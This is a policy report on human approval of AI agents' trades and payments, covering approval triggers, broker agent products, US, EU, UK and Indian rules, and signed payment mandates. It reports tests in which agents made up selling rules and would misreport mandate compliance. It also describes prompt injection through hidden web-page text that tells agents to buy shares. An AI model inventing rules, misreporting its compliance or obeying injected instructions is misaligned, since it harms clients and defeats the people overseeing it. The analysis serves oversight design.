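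This trigger misses mistakes that each cost little but that the agent keeps repeating. An agent can also reach an irreversible result through steps that each look harmless. For example, it might move cash into another of the client's own accounts, from which a standing instruction sends everything to an outside payee. The trigger therefore has to apply at the last step where someone can still stop the payment.

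For payments, the draft's restriction on direct access is safer than any trigger. An agent that cannot log in to the payment system cannot send money, however it splits or describes the request. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a non-binding paper from Dubai's financial regulator, treats an agent's capability, access and intended authority as separate. If a firm wants an agent only to prepare payments, it should not give the agent the password needed to send them.

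### Departures from the mandate

Software can easily check the numerical terms of a mandate, such as a 20% limit on any one fund, but checking whether a bond fund is "safe" is much harder.

The firm could have a second AI model compare each order with the client's instructions, which would probably catch some misreadings. But a model from the same supplier might misread the instructions in the same way. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* makes a similar point about the whole financial system, where firms' controls could fail together if they rely on the same few models.

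The firm should not let the agent judge whether its own actions are within its mandate. In some of DX Research Group's tests before launch, the rate at which agents made up rules about when to sell was 57%. It fell to 3% after the company changed the instructions, partly by presenting the agent's earlier reasoning as background instead of precedent. An agent following an invented rule would probably report that the sale complied with its mandate, so a trigger that relied on that report would not hold the order for approval.

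### Low confidence

Some AI systems score their confidence in each output, and the FSB draft lists a low score as one reason for a person to step in. This trigger works best when the agent has conflicting data or a vague instruction, such as "take a bit less risk". It misses mistakes that get a high score, as could have happened when the retired client's agent took "safe income" to mean the highest yield.

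Before a firm relies on an agent's confidence scores, it should compare them with results. If the agent was at least 95% confident in each of 1,000 past orders, no more than about 50 should have been wrong. If reviewers find 200 mistakes, the scores are too high to use as a trigger for human approval. Staff can also defeat the trigger by lowering the confidence threshold until the interruptions stop.

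Another method is to run the same task several times and compare the answers. If the agent proposes selling $5,000 of a fund in one run, $5,500 in another and $40,000 in a third, a person should review the proposals before the agent sells anything. The extra runs cost money and take time, and they do not help if the agent makes the same mistake each time.

### Market stress

A market stress trigger holds orders for human approval when prices move sharply or the data is out of date. The agent may never have faced such conditions in testing, and a person may know of news that the agent has missed. The trigger doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes in calm markets. It can also miss trouble in a single bond if it tracks only a broad index, and a slow fall of 1% a day may never set it off.

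It also sends people the most orders when they have the least time to read them. If the agent is trying to cut a client's losses, waiting for approval could make them worse. The firm might let small sales through and hold everything else, but if many firms did this, their agents could sell into a falling market together.

Agents can act alike without coordinating. In DX Research Group's live trial, each customer had an account, called a vault, with its own agent. The agents could not communicate, but 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same asset within one hour. The agents were all watching the same market, and each purchase changed what the others saw. A firm with many agents can add a trigger that holds further orders once, say, a fifth of its agents have bought the same asset within an hour. The trigger would not detect the same behaviour at other firms.

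### A trigger table for one agent

Suppose a wealth manager's agent rebalances a $1 million portfolio for one client. The target is 60% in share funds and 40% in bond funds. The agent may choose from ten exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade on an exchange like shares, and the mandate allows no more than 20% of the money in any one of them. The firm might start with these settings:

| Trigger | An order or payment waits if | Who decides |
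|---|---|---|
| Value | It is worth more than $25,000 | One reviewer, or two above $100,000 |
| Cumulative exposure | It takes purchases plus sales above $100,000 in five trading days | One reviewer, who sees all the orders in that period |
| New instrument or counterparty | The fund is not one of the ten, or the payee or its bank details are new | The portfolio manager for a fund, two reviewers for a payee |
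| Irreversibility | Undoing it within a week would cost more than 1%, or it takes cash out of the account | One reviewer, and a person sends any cash |
| Departure from mandate | It takes one fund above 15% of the portfolio (software blocks it above 20%) | The portfolio manager |
| Low confidence | Three runs of the task differ by more than $10,000 for any fund | One reviewer |
| Market stress | The fund has moved 4% since the previous close, or its price is more than five minutes old | The portfolio manager |

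Share prices then rise until share funds make up 65.4% of the portfolio. To return to 60%, the agent has to sell $54,000 of share funds and buy $54,000 of bond funds. It sells and buys $18,000 each on Monday, then $24,000 each on Tuesday. None of these trades waits for human approval, and the week's total so far is $84,000, counting both sales and purchases.

On Wednesday the agent prepares the last $12,000 sale and $12,000 purchase. If the orders were tested separately, the sale would bring the total to $96,000 and go through, but the purchase would bring it to $108,000 and wait, leaving the client with $12,000 in cash. The firm should therefore test linked orders together and hold or release them as a pair. The reviewer sees that the week's trades bring the portfolio back to its target and approves both orders. Any further orders that week will also wait. On the following Monday the first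 day's $36,000 drops out of the total, and small orders can go through again.

On Thursday the agent proposes moving $9,000 into a cheaper bond fund that is not among the ten. The amount is small, but the order waits for the portfolio manager's approval because nobody at the firm has examined the fund.

The firm can test these settings by running last year's orders through them, along with some planted errors. Suppose a $25,000 value trigger holds 30 of 600 orders, and the full set of triggers catches eight of ten planted errors. Lowering the value trigger to $10,000 holds 210 orders, and the full set then catches nine errors. The firm has to decide whether catching one more error is worth reviewing 180 more orders, which depends on how much the error would cost and how many reviewers the firm has.

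The firm should also decide what happens if nobody responds to an approval request. A request for a purchase can usually lapse at the end of the day, but a request for a margin payment cannot, so it should go to a second reviewer well before the payment deadline.

The table needs a rule for when to tighten approval requirements. Every order could require approval for the next ten trading days if reviewers have rejected more than five of the last 50 held orders. The same could apply after a material change to the agent's model, instructions, memory or tools, which is when DX Research Group recommends re-evaluating the agent.

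None of these triggers would catch an agent that fails to act. If share funds reach 70% of the portfolio and the agent does nothing, there is no order to hold for approval. The firm needs a separate alert for inaction, for example when the portfolio has been more than seven percentage points from its target for two days.

### Approving an order, a batch or the mandate

A reviewer who approves orders one at a time can check each one's price and size closely but may miss their combined effect. Each of the retired client's bond purchases might have looked reasonable to her if she had seen them over two weeks, mixed in with other clients' orders.

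Approving orders as a batch lets the reviewer see how they fit together. The wealth manager's agent could have presented all six orders on Monday as one proposal, with the client's portfolio before and after. Batching works well for rebalancing, which can usually wait an hour, but poorly for an agent that quotes bond prices, because its prices would be out of date before anyone approved them. A reviewer can also miss a bad order in a long list. The software should put the most unusual orders at the top and show totals for each client and fund, so that a reviewer with 400 orders can see that one client is putting 60% of her savings into a single bond fund.

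Approving only the mandate lets the agent act at full speed, but the person has to anticipate what it might do. In DX Research Group's trial, which used this approach for 21 days from February 2026, the owners of 3,505 vaults described their strategies in ordinary language and chose some fixed settings. Their agents traded 12 assets, and the owners could pause an agent or close the vault at any time. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly four a day for each vault, which an attentive owner could have approved. But checking every decision, including those not to trade, would have been impractical because the company ran the model about 7.5 million times, or around 100 times a day for each vault.

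DX Research Group says the trial shows that such controls are feasible, but not that they are safe in general or that the agents invest well. The trial covered one small market for three weeks and used one family of models.

Most firms will probably combine the three. The wealth manager could have the client approve the mandate, a reviewer approve large rebalances as a batch, and the portfolio manager approve any new fund separately.

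### The dispute over what counts as approval

The FSB received more than 120 responses to its draft, including from banks, card networks, campaign groups, technology companies and individuals (FSB, 2026). Industry bodies mostly wanted to keep the practices from becoming detailed rules. GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other capital market firms worldwide, asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in all circumstances. It thinks that for lower-risk uses, automated checks and alerts may work as well as manual reviews that add little, and may be easier to sustain. It also wants firms to decide for themselves which uses are material.

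Letting a firm decide which actions need human approval is reasonable for an agent that drafts internal notes. It is riskier for an agent that trades, because the firm can set the approval triggers too loosely, just as it can with pre-trade limits. A supervisor can check for this by asking how many of the orders held for approval the reviewers changed or rejected last year.

GFMA also argues that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice, and that a formal review step is not enough. DX Research Group agrees but wants the FSB to spell out what makes an approval work. The approver must see the exact action and the relevant circumstances. The approval must come from an authenticated person and expire after a set time, and nobody should be able to change the order between approval and submission. Suppose a reviewer approves the purchase of 1,000 fund units at up to $20.10 each,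 valid for ten minutes. If the agent then raises the price to $20.50, or sends the order an hour later, the software should reject the order and ask for approval again.

GFMA and DX Research Group both have interests at stake, since GFMA's members would have to pay for the reviewers and DX Research Group publishes control designs based on its own system. But DX Research Group's conditions are sensible and fairly cheap to meet, and they prevent an agent from sending a different order from the one a person approved, which GFMA's wording does not rule out. A firm could adopt them without waiting for a regulator, but it would still need a way to detect reviewers who approve orders without reading the information they are shown.

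Some respondents thought that even effective oversight leaves other problems unsolved. Devin argues in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that oversight does not always show why relying on a particular AI output was justified at the time. For example, a log entry of "approved, 10:42" does not record why the reviewer thought a bond fund was suitable. Foveal Risk Advisory objects that Sound Practice 10 treats oversight as a firm's internal matter and leaves out the payment rights of consumers, who may never have agreed to what the agent did.

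In wholesale trading, the FMSB's February 2026 review relies more on fixed limits and supervision by traders than on approval. The traders and their firm remain accountable for orders that nobody approved individually, as they already are with trading algorithms.

That works as long as the people accountable for the agent can predict roughly what it will do. A desk head who cannot would have good reason to hold more of its orders for approval, even if all were within its limits.

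## Handling orders from a customer's own AI agent

A wealth manager chooses its agent, decides which orders to hold for approval, and pays people to review them. When a retail investor connects her own agent to her brokerage account, the broker may know little about the agent except the orders it sends. If anyone approves those orders, it is the investor, probably on her phone and with no training in reviewing orders.

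The practice is spreading quickly. Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* (2026) counted five US brokers with live products. Finder is a comparison site that earns referral fees from some of the companies it covers.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood (2026), a large US retail broker, launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026 to let customers have an outside AI agent trade for them. Suppose an investor has $40,000 of shares at Robinhood and wants an agent to manage another $5,000. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, she picks an AI service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and gives it a link to Robinhood's server. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents take actions in other companies' software. She then logs in to Robinhood on a computer, opens a separate agentic account and deposits the $5,000.

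The agent can trade only in the new account, but it can read all her Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. Keeping that account separate protects her $40,000 from bad trades, but it doesn't protect her privacy, because Robinhood no longer controls the data once it reaches the AI company.

Next, she tells the agent what to do. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by at least 2% in a day. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed separate tools for simulating an order, which returns any warnings, and for placing it, so an agent could presumably skip the simulation. Robinhood sends a notification to her phone whenever the agent trades, and she can follow its trades and profits in the app. She can disconnect the agent with one tap.

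When Robinhood launched trading through customers' own AI agents, whether a trade waited for the customer's approval depended largely on what the customer had told the agent. Robinhood promised order previews "when appropriate", but its help pages warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had asked it to. The checkpoint was therefore an instruction to the agent, which is the least reliable way to implement one. By contrast, customers who used the companion credit card could choose to approve every purchase.

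On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app without outside software. Approval of each trade is on by default, and the customer can turn it off at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, adds that users can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have them yet. It also reported that agents could now trade options and crypto, which can lose value much faster than most shares.

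More than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September, and Robinhood said agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, although many were probably look-ups, such as price checks, rather than trades. Finder cites later Robinhood figures of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 per account.

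### Limits and confirmations on other platforms

Coinbase, a US crypto exchange that also offers shares, relies more on spending limits. When it launched Coinbase for Agents in June, it compared the product to giving an agent a gift card instead of a bank account. But customers could also let the agent use their main account, and Coinbase planned to add limits on the size of trades later.

Coinbase now lets the customer set a maximum for each order and for all orders in any 24 hours. Its servers refuse any order that would exceed either limit, and the agent can't change the limits. If the customer sets a limit of $500 per order, the servers will refuse a $2,000 order from an agent that misread "buy $200 of ether". There is no cap unless the customer sets one. The limits also don't apply when an agent closes a position, so an agent told to "take some profit" could sell the whole holding in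 one order. The agent can't withdraw the customer's money, except to make payments of up to about $5 each for market data and research.

The choice of AI model can affect whether anyone confirms a Coinbase order. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately. Coinbase also mentions confirmation cards for some ChatGPT orders, however. It warns that less capable models may order the wrong product and advises customers to tell these models to ask before ordering. A customer who switches models to save money could lose a checkpoint without noticing.

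Public, another US broker, asks for approval only once. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer describes a plan, such as buying $100 of bitcoin after every 5% fall, and Public's AI turns it into screens for her to confirm. Public then carries out the trades without alerting her in advance or asking again, until she or Public stops the plan. Public's *Agents* explains that an approved plan runs the same way every time. The plan is therefore closer to a trading algorithm than to an AI agent, and she can check its rules before it starts. But the rules can become unsuitable later, for example if she loses her job and the plan keeps buying bitcoin because she forgets to stop it.

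Two other brokers in Finder's comparison accept outside agents. Webull requires customers to confirm every order, while moomoo lets them choose between automatic execution and approving each trade.

| Product | Who provides the agent | Does each trade wait for the customer? | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer | It depends on her instructions. Robinhood was still rolling out its own approvals in November | The money in the separate account |
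| Robinhood Agents | Robinhood, with a model from an AI company | Yes, unless she turns approvals off | The money in the separate account and any trade limits she sets |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer | It depends on the model and her instructions | Optional order limits and an optional separate portfolio |
| Public's Agents | Public | No. She approves the plan | The terms of the plan |
| Webull | The customer | Yes | Optional limits on order size, value and securities |
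| moomoo | The customer | She chooses | The rules she sets |

### Whose decision is the trade?

Robinhood and Public call this kind of trading self-directed, meaning the customer makes the investment decisions and the broker carries them out. When a US broker recommends a trade to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires it to act in her best interest and consider her finances and goals. If it only executes her order, as in self-directed trading, it generally does not have to check whether the trade suits her.

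The label fits some of Robinhood's sample instructions better than others. An agent told to buy $100 of a named stock after every 2% fall has almost nothing to decide. But Robinhood also suggests asking an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the agent to choose every company. A human paid to do that would probably have to register as an investment adviser.

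FINRA Rule 3260 on discretionary orders probably doesn't apply to an outside agent, because the agent acts for the customer, not the broker. The rule would be easier to apply if the broker supplied the agent and the agent chose the stocks.

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens following an agent's suggestion to following one from the internet or a friend. This argument is persuasive for an agent the customer brings herself, but weaker for Robinhood Agents, because Robinhood selects the available models, connects them to her portfolio and plans to charge for most of them. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, it explained that the more closely a message is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. An agent that reads her portfolio and proposes selling $3,000 of one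 stock has tailored its message very closely to her.

Coinbase has been more cautious with its own in-app agent, Coinbase Advisor, than with agents that customers connect themselves. It offers Coinbase Advisor, which recommends investments, through a subsidiary registered as an adviser with the SEC, and so accepts an adviser's duties for it.

The AI company might also be an investment adviser, which US law defines as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that this definition excludes publishers of impersonal advice, such as a newsletter that every subscriber receives. Advice that responds to one person's holdings is hard to describe as impersonal. The AI company can argue that it sells a general-purpose model and that the customer chose to use it for investing. As with futures advice, this defence is weaker for a company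 that markets its agent for trading than for one whose users discovered they could connect it to a broker.

A broker has to supervise the orders it receives from a customer's own AI agent. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. That may be true of the software, but Robinhood must still apply pre-trade controls to the agents' orders, watch for manipulation, keep records and have a principal review transactions. Customers cannot waive these duties, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or with FINRA's rules. For example, if 500 customers' agents all start buying the same thinly traded stock within a minute, Robinhood can't ignore it just because other companies built the agents.

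### Who pays for a misread instruction

Suppose the investor tells her outside agent to put $500 a month into a share fund, but the agent invests all $5,000 at once. The fund falls 8% before she notices and sells. She loses $400 instead of the $40 she would have lost on a $500 purchase.

Robinhood's terms make her responsible for the loss. Her claim against Robinhood would be weak, because it correctly executed an order from an agent she had authorised. At launch, Robinhood said its support team could compare what a customer had asked for with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. But the team probably wouldn't have her full instructions if she gave them in another company's software, so she should keep a copy of the conversation.

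She could also complain to the AI company. Such companies usually limit their liability in their terms of use, and she would have to show that the model was defective or that the company had been careless. A lawsuit would cost far more than the extra $360 she lost.

On Public, the broker's own AI might misread the instruction, but the customer would then have confirmed the mistake on screen. Public's agreement excludes liability for damages related to what the AI produces and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply only as far as the law permits, but a customer who had paid nothing would find it hard to recover anything.

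The customer has a better claim when the broker's own control fails. If she sets a $500 limit at Coinbase and its servers accept an $800 order subject to that limit, she has to prove only that Coinbase accepted an order it had promised to refuse, not what the agent understood. A broker-enforced limit therefore gives her better evidence and some protection from large mistakes.

### The letter to the SEC

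On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins to ask who is responsible when customers' AI agents trade. Their letter contains 13 questions, and they requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

The most important question for brokers is whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties. The lawmakers also asked what liability AI developers bear, when they would have to register, and whether they must act in the customer's best interest. They asked whether the SEC had approved any of these products before launch, and whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, and procedures for approving trades.

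Some of the lawmakers' questions were about risks that brokers' disclaimers do little to address. For example, they asked whether the SEC had assessed prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A web page about a small company could contain hidden text telling agents to buy its shares. The customer would learn of the purchase from a notification, and by then the fraudster might already have sold her the shares.

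The signatories were in the minority party and could not force the SEC to answer. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have been published since.

The same post notes that Atkins had already stated the general principle in a May speech that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This seems to cover an agent that the broker offers in its own app, but it is unclear who has "deployed" the agent when one company builds it, the customer connects it and the broker only provides the account. The SEC will have to answer that question before a broker can know how far its responsibility extends.

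The SEC seems unlikely to require customers to approve each trade while Atkins is chairman. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he warned that the SEC can suffocate innovation if it is too slow, too rigid or too suspicious of anything new.

### India's rules for retail algorithms

India requires brokers and exchanges to identify trading software and control its access to the market, but it doesn't require anyone to approve individual trades. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, issued its framework for retail algorithmic trading in February 2025. After several delays, it took effect for all brokers on 1 April 2026. SEBI wrote the framework for conventional algorithms, but it covers automated orders that retail investors send through a broker's software connection. It should therefore also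 cover most orders from AI agents.

An investor who builds her own algorithm must register it with the exchange, through her broker, if it sends more than ten orders a second. Slower algorithms don't need to be registered, but their orders still carry a generic tag that marks them as algorithmic. Each registered algorithm has its own identifier, so the exchange can trace its orders and stop it without stopping others. The investor may share a registered algorithm only with close family.

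Companies that provide algorithms to investors must register with the exchange and work through a broker, who must handle customers' complaints. The rules are stricter for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce. Their providers must register as research analysts, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register an algorithm again if its logic changes.

The broker must also know where the orders come from. An investor's software can normally connect only from a fixed internet address she has registered with the broker, and she must pass two-factor authentication. The UK has no equivalent yet, although the Mills Review recommended a common protocol for identifying agents and their authority.

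Some of these rules fit AI agents badly. A company that sells a trading agent would presumably have to treat it as a black box, since even a language model's developer can't fully explain how the model reaches a decision. It is also hard to say when a model update has changed the agent's logic, as with material changes under the UK rules. The fixed address requirement is awkward for an agent that runs on an AI company's servers, because thousands of customers may share the same addresses.

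The order-rate threshold, like the controls at US futures exchanges, does little to protect a customer whose agent misunderstands her. The agent that invested $5,000 too early did so with a single order. Even over a full day, an agent could send 225,000 orders without exceeding ten a second, because India's main share-trading session lasts six and a quarter hours.

Order tags would still be useful in the United States. After a sudden fall in a stock's price, a regulator could see how many of the sales came from customers' agents without asking every broker. The tags would also help with CFTC chairman Selig's concern about finding the customer behind an agent's trades. They would work best if they also identified the agent's model and provider, which India's generic tag does not do.

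### Is an alert after the trade enough?

Brokers can reasonably argue that a separate account and timely alerts are enough. The investor decides how much money to put at risk, and she could have made the same trades by hand without anyone asking whether they were wise. Robinhood also presents its official connection as a replacement for workarounds and unofficial software. An official connection at least lets the broker see which orders come from an agent and cut the agent off.

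Critics object that a notification sent after a trade comes too late to be a checkpoint for it. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* said at the launch that agents could trade without approval of each transaction and that this raised new questions about oversight. Robinhood's own disclosures warn that agentic trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", which makes it harder to argue that alerts are sufficient.

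Critics are right that an alert sent after a trade can't prevent that trade, but it can let the investor stop the next one. If an agent wrongly buys $100 of a stock every hour starting at 10:00 and the investor looks at her phone at 12:30, she can stop it at $300. If the agent puts all $5,000 into the stock at 10:00, she sees the alert only after all the money is spent.

A daily limit of, say, $500 would make alerts more useful, because once the agent reached it, the customer would have until the next day to read the alert and disconnect the agent. Brokers could set such limits by default and let customers raise them. Coinbase already has the necessary controls, but its customers have no limit unless they set one.

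Approving each trade gives the customer more protection, as long as she reads what she approves. Robinhood therefore improved on its May launch by turning approvals on by default in its app. But approvals will not work well with Loops, a feature that Robinhood described as "coming soon" in September and that will let agents trade on standing instructions, including overnight. An order at 3 a.m. will wait for approval until the customer wakes up, and the price may have moved by then. If she turns approvals off to avoid the delay, she will find out about the trade only after it has happened.

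## Authorising payments made by an AI agent

Webull chooses to ask its customers to confirm every order, but banks in the EU and the UK have to get the customer's approval of the amount and the recipient before sending most online payments. They began doing so in 2019.

This human checkpoint applies to payments but not trades, mainly because money is easier to steal through a payment. A thief who buys shares through a customer's brokerage account leaves them in her name, but if he breaks into her bank account, he can send the money to himself and withdraw it within minutes. The bank therefore has to check that the account holder wants to pay this amount to this recipient, but not whether she is getting a good deal.

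### Two factors, one amount and one payee

The legal name for the check is strong customer authentication. It comes from PSD2, the EU's 2015 payment services directive, which the UK wrote into its own law before leaving the EU. The customer must prove her identity with elements from at least two of three categories: something only she knows (such as a PIN), something only she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not also get the others.

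For an online payment, the approval must also apply to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. Suppose a customer's banking app shows "€80 to Bookshop" and she approves it with her thumbprint. This creates a code that works only for that payment. If someone changes the amount to €800 or replaces the bookshop with another payee, the code fails and the bank has to ask her again.

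Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that an agent cannot enter a PIN or provide a fingerprint in the conventional sense. A customer could give the agent her password and let it read the codes sent to her phone. The bank would then see two factors, but the agent would hold both, so anyone who hijacked it would have both too. The customer would probably also be breaking her duty to keep her credentials safe.

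Freshfields suggests instead giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, to show that the customer has already authenticated. It adds that none of the current rules explicitly provides for authentication by anyone other than a human, so firms may need to ask their regulator. The main difficulty is dynamic linking, which ties authentication to a specific amount and payee, because a token for "a flight up to €250" has a maximum price but no payee.

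Consent is a separate requirement. The law firm Ashurst explains that a payment counts as authorised under PSD2 only if the payer has consented to it. She and her bank can agree on how she consents, and she can consent to a series of payments. She could therefore consent in advance to whatever her agent buys within certain limits. Her bank would still have to authenticate her for each payment, unless an exemption applied.

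### Payments that need no fresh approval

The present EU rules have several exemptions, and agents can use some of them. The UK's exemptions are similar, with amounts in pounds.

| Type of payment | Condition | Can an agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each. The bank must authenticate again after €100 in total or five payments | Yes, for things like parking or a news article |
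| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, after the customer has authenticated the series | Yes, until the price changes |
| Trusted payees | The customer has added the payee to a list at her bank | Yes, but only she can add a payee |
| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, if the payment looks normal and the provider has a low enough fraud rate | Sometimes, but the agent has no control over it |
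| Payments started by the payee | The customer has given the payee a mandate and takes no part in the payment itself | Yes, if she knows the payee in advance |

The trusted payee exemption suits an agent that orders groceries from the same supermarket every week. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* mentions it as one possible route, along with authenticating the customer once when she sets up the agent, but cautions that such arrangements must satisfy the authentication rules in substance as well as form.

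The low-risk exemption is less dependable because an agent's payments may not look normal. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise an alert when several payment requests arrive in quick succession, which usually means someone has taken over the account. An agent booking a train, a hotel and a museum in ten seconds would look much the same. Providers can always choose to authenticate a payment even when it qualifies for an exemption.

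PSD2 does not settle how the last row in the table applies to payments made by an AI agent. An agent that checks out at an online shop is acting for the customer, so the payment would seem to come from her and need her authentication. The company that runs the agent could avoid this by becoming the payee. The customer would give it a mandate to charge her card, and it would buy the flight and charge her for it. But the company would then be handling her purchase, and perhaps her money, and might need a licence.

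Under PSD2, a payer can also ask her bank for a refund after a payee-initiated payment if she never agreed to an exact amount and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to do so.

Companies' payment providers can also skip strong customer authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems, such as a direct link between a company's accounting software and its bank, if the authorities are satisfied that these systems are just as secure. An agent in a treasury department may therefore be able to pay hundreds of suppliers a day without anyone having to authenticate the payments.

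### Reform in the EU and the UK

A Payment Services Regulation is due to replace most of these EU rules in about two years. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to none. According to the Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, which would be late 2028 if the EU publishes it early in 2027.

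The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps both strong customer authentication and dynamic linking. Payments started by the payee would stay outside the requirement only if the payer has no "interaction or involvement" in them. It also makes some changes that affect agents:

- The customer would have to authenticate herself when she remotely orders a tokenised payment instrument, such as a digital version of her card for an agent to use.
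- She could set a maximum for each payment or period, and the bank could not change it on its own. If she raised it online, the new limit would by default take effect only after four hours.
- Her bank could pay a supplier varying amounts at the supplier's request without authenticating her each time, if she had authenticated an agreement that set out how often and how much.

The first change would put a human checkpoint at the moment the customer gives an agent the means to pay. The four-hour delay would also help if someone hijacked the agent and tried to raise its limit.

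None of this creates an exemption for agents. The European Banking Authority, which writes the technical standards, may base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. It could perhaps use these criteria to exempt small payments that an agent makes under a signed mandate. Its draft standards are due a year after the regulation enters into force, so companies designing agents now don't yet know whether such payments will be exempt.

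In July 2026, the UK's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) confirmed that the government would revoke the authentication provisions so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. It cited a review which found that the existing standards had reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. The consultation also asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider the same question, and the FCA was still asking about agent-instructed payments in November. The existing rules apply until new ones replace them.

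The government also plans to require banks to accept mandates for variable recurring payments. The customer approves limits once, and a payment company can then start payments of different sizes from her bank account. This suits agents because the bank can store the limits where the agent cannot change them.

UK banks can already hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours if they need time to contact the customer. The EU text would generally require banks to contact the payer when they suspect fraud, but not for instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. Software would have to make the decision on instant transfers.

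### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law makes banks bear most of the loss from unauthorised transfers rather than requiring strong customer authentication. This gives banks a reason to prevent such transfers in whatever way they think works best.

Regulation E, the main rule for consumers, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, or more if she does not report the unauthorised transfers on her statement within 60 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that the bank cannot increase her liability because she was negligent.

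These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Under the definition that Lexaris reproduces, someone other than the customer must have made the transfer without actual authority, and the customer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card or login details to, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use them. The official commentary, reprinted in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives a family member or co-worker as an example of such a person. If she lends her brother her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $500, she is liable for the full $500.

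It is less clear how this applies to software, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer bears the loss, either because she gave her details to the company behind the agent, which is an organisation, or because the agent is her tool and she made the transfer herself.

Tang (2026), writing for the law firm Goodwin in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, considers this dispute between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour. That is probably right for an agent that exceeds its instructions. I am less sure about an agent that a fraudster has hijacked with instructions hidden on a web page. If a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing her account details, the CFPB says she has not "furnished" them, so the bank must cover the loss. But when an agent is hijacked, the customer has willingly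 given her details to an honest company, and the fraudster has tricked only the agent. No US rule specifies which principle applies.

A customer who no longer trusts her agent should tell her bank as well as the AI company, because transfers the agent makes after the bank is notified can count as unauthorised.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which gives her another way to recover her money. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Tang thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But she can still dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. In practice the seller then bears the loss. Tang warns sellers that customers who merely dislike what their agent chose may describe their complaint as a delivery problem.

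Businesses have much less protection. State law lets a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If a payment order passes that procedure and the bank accepts it in good faith, the order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives its agent everything needed to pass the procedure has therefore removed its own checkpoint. It should reserve one step for an employee, or for two employees when the sum is large, as the FSB's draft suggested.

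Tang regards the dispute between the customer and the agent's provider as the real risk, because no statute covers it. Courts would have to decide each case on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google and the two largest card networks have designed systems that use digital signatures to create those records. The customer's phone holds a secret key, which she unlocks with her fingerprint to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from her phone and that nobody has changed the message since.

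Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Agentic Payment Research's *Introduction and Taxonomy* describes its aim as closing the "authorisation gap" between a casual request for a flight and a specific payment that a bank can trust. In the original version, the customer can approve a purchase in two ways:

- **While she is present.** The seller signs a basket with the exact items and price, and she signs the same basket. This is pre-execution approval.
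- **In advance.** She signs an intent mandate, which contains the agent's restatement of her request, an expiry time and any other conditions, such as a list of permitted sellers or a requirement that the ticket be refundable. The agent can then buy without her when it finds a match.

The card network and the bank learn from a separate payment mandate that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The restatement of the customer's request lets her notice a misunderstanding before she signs.

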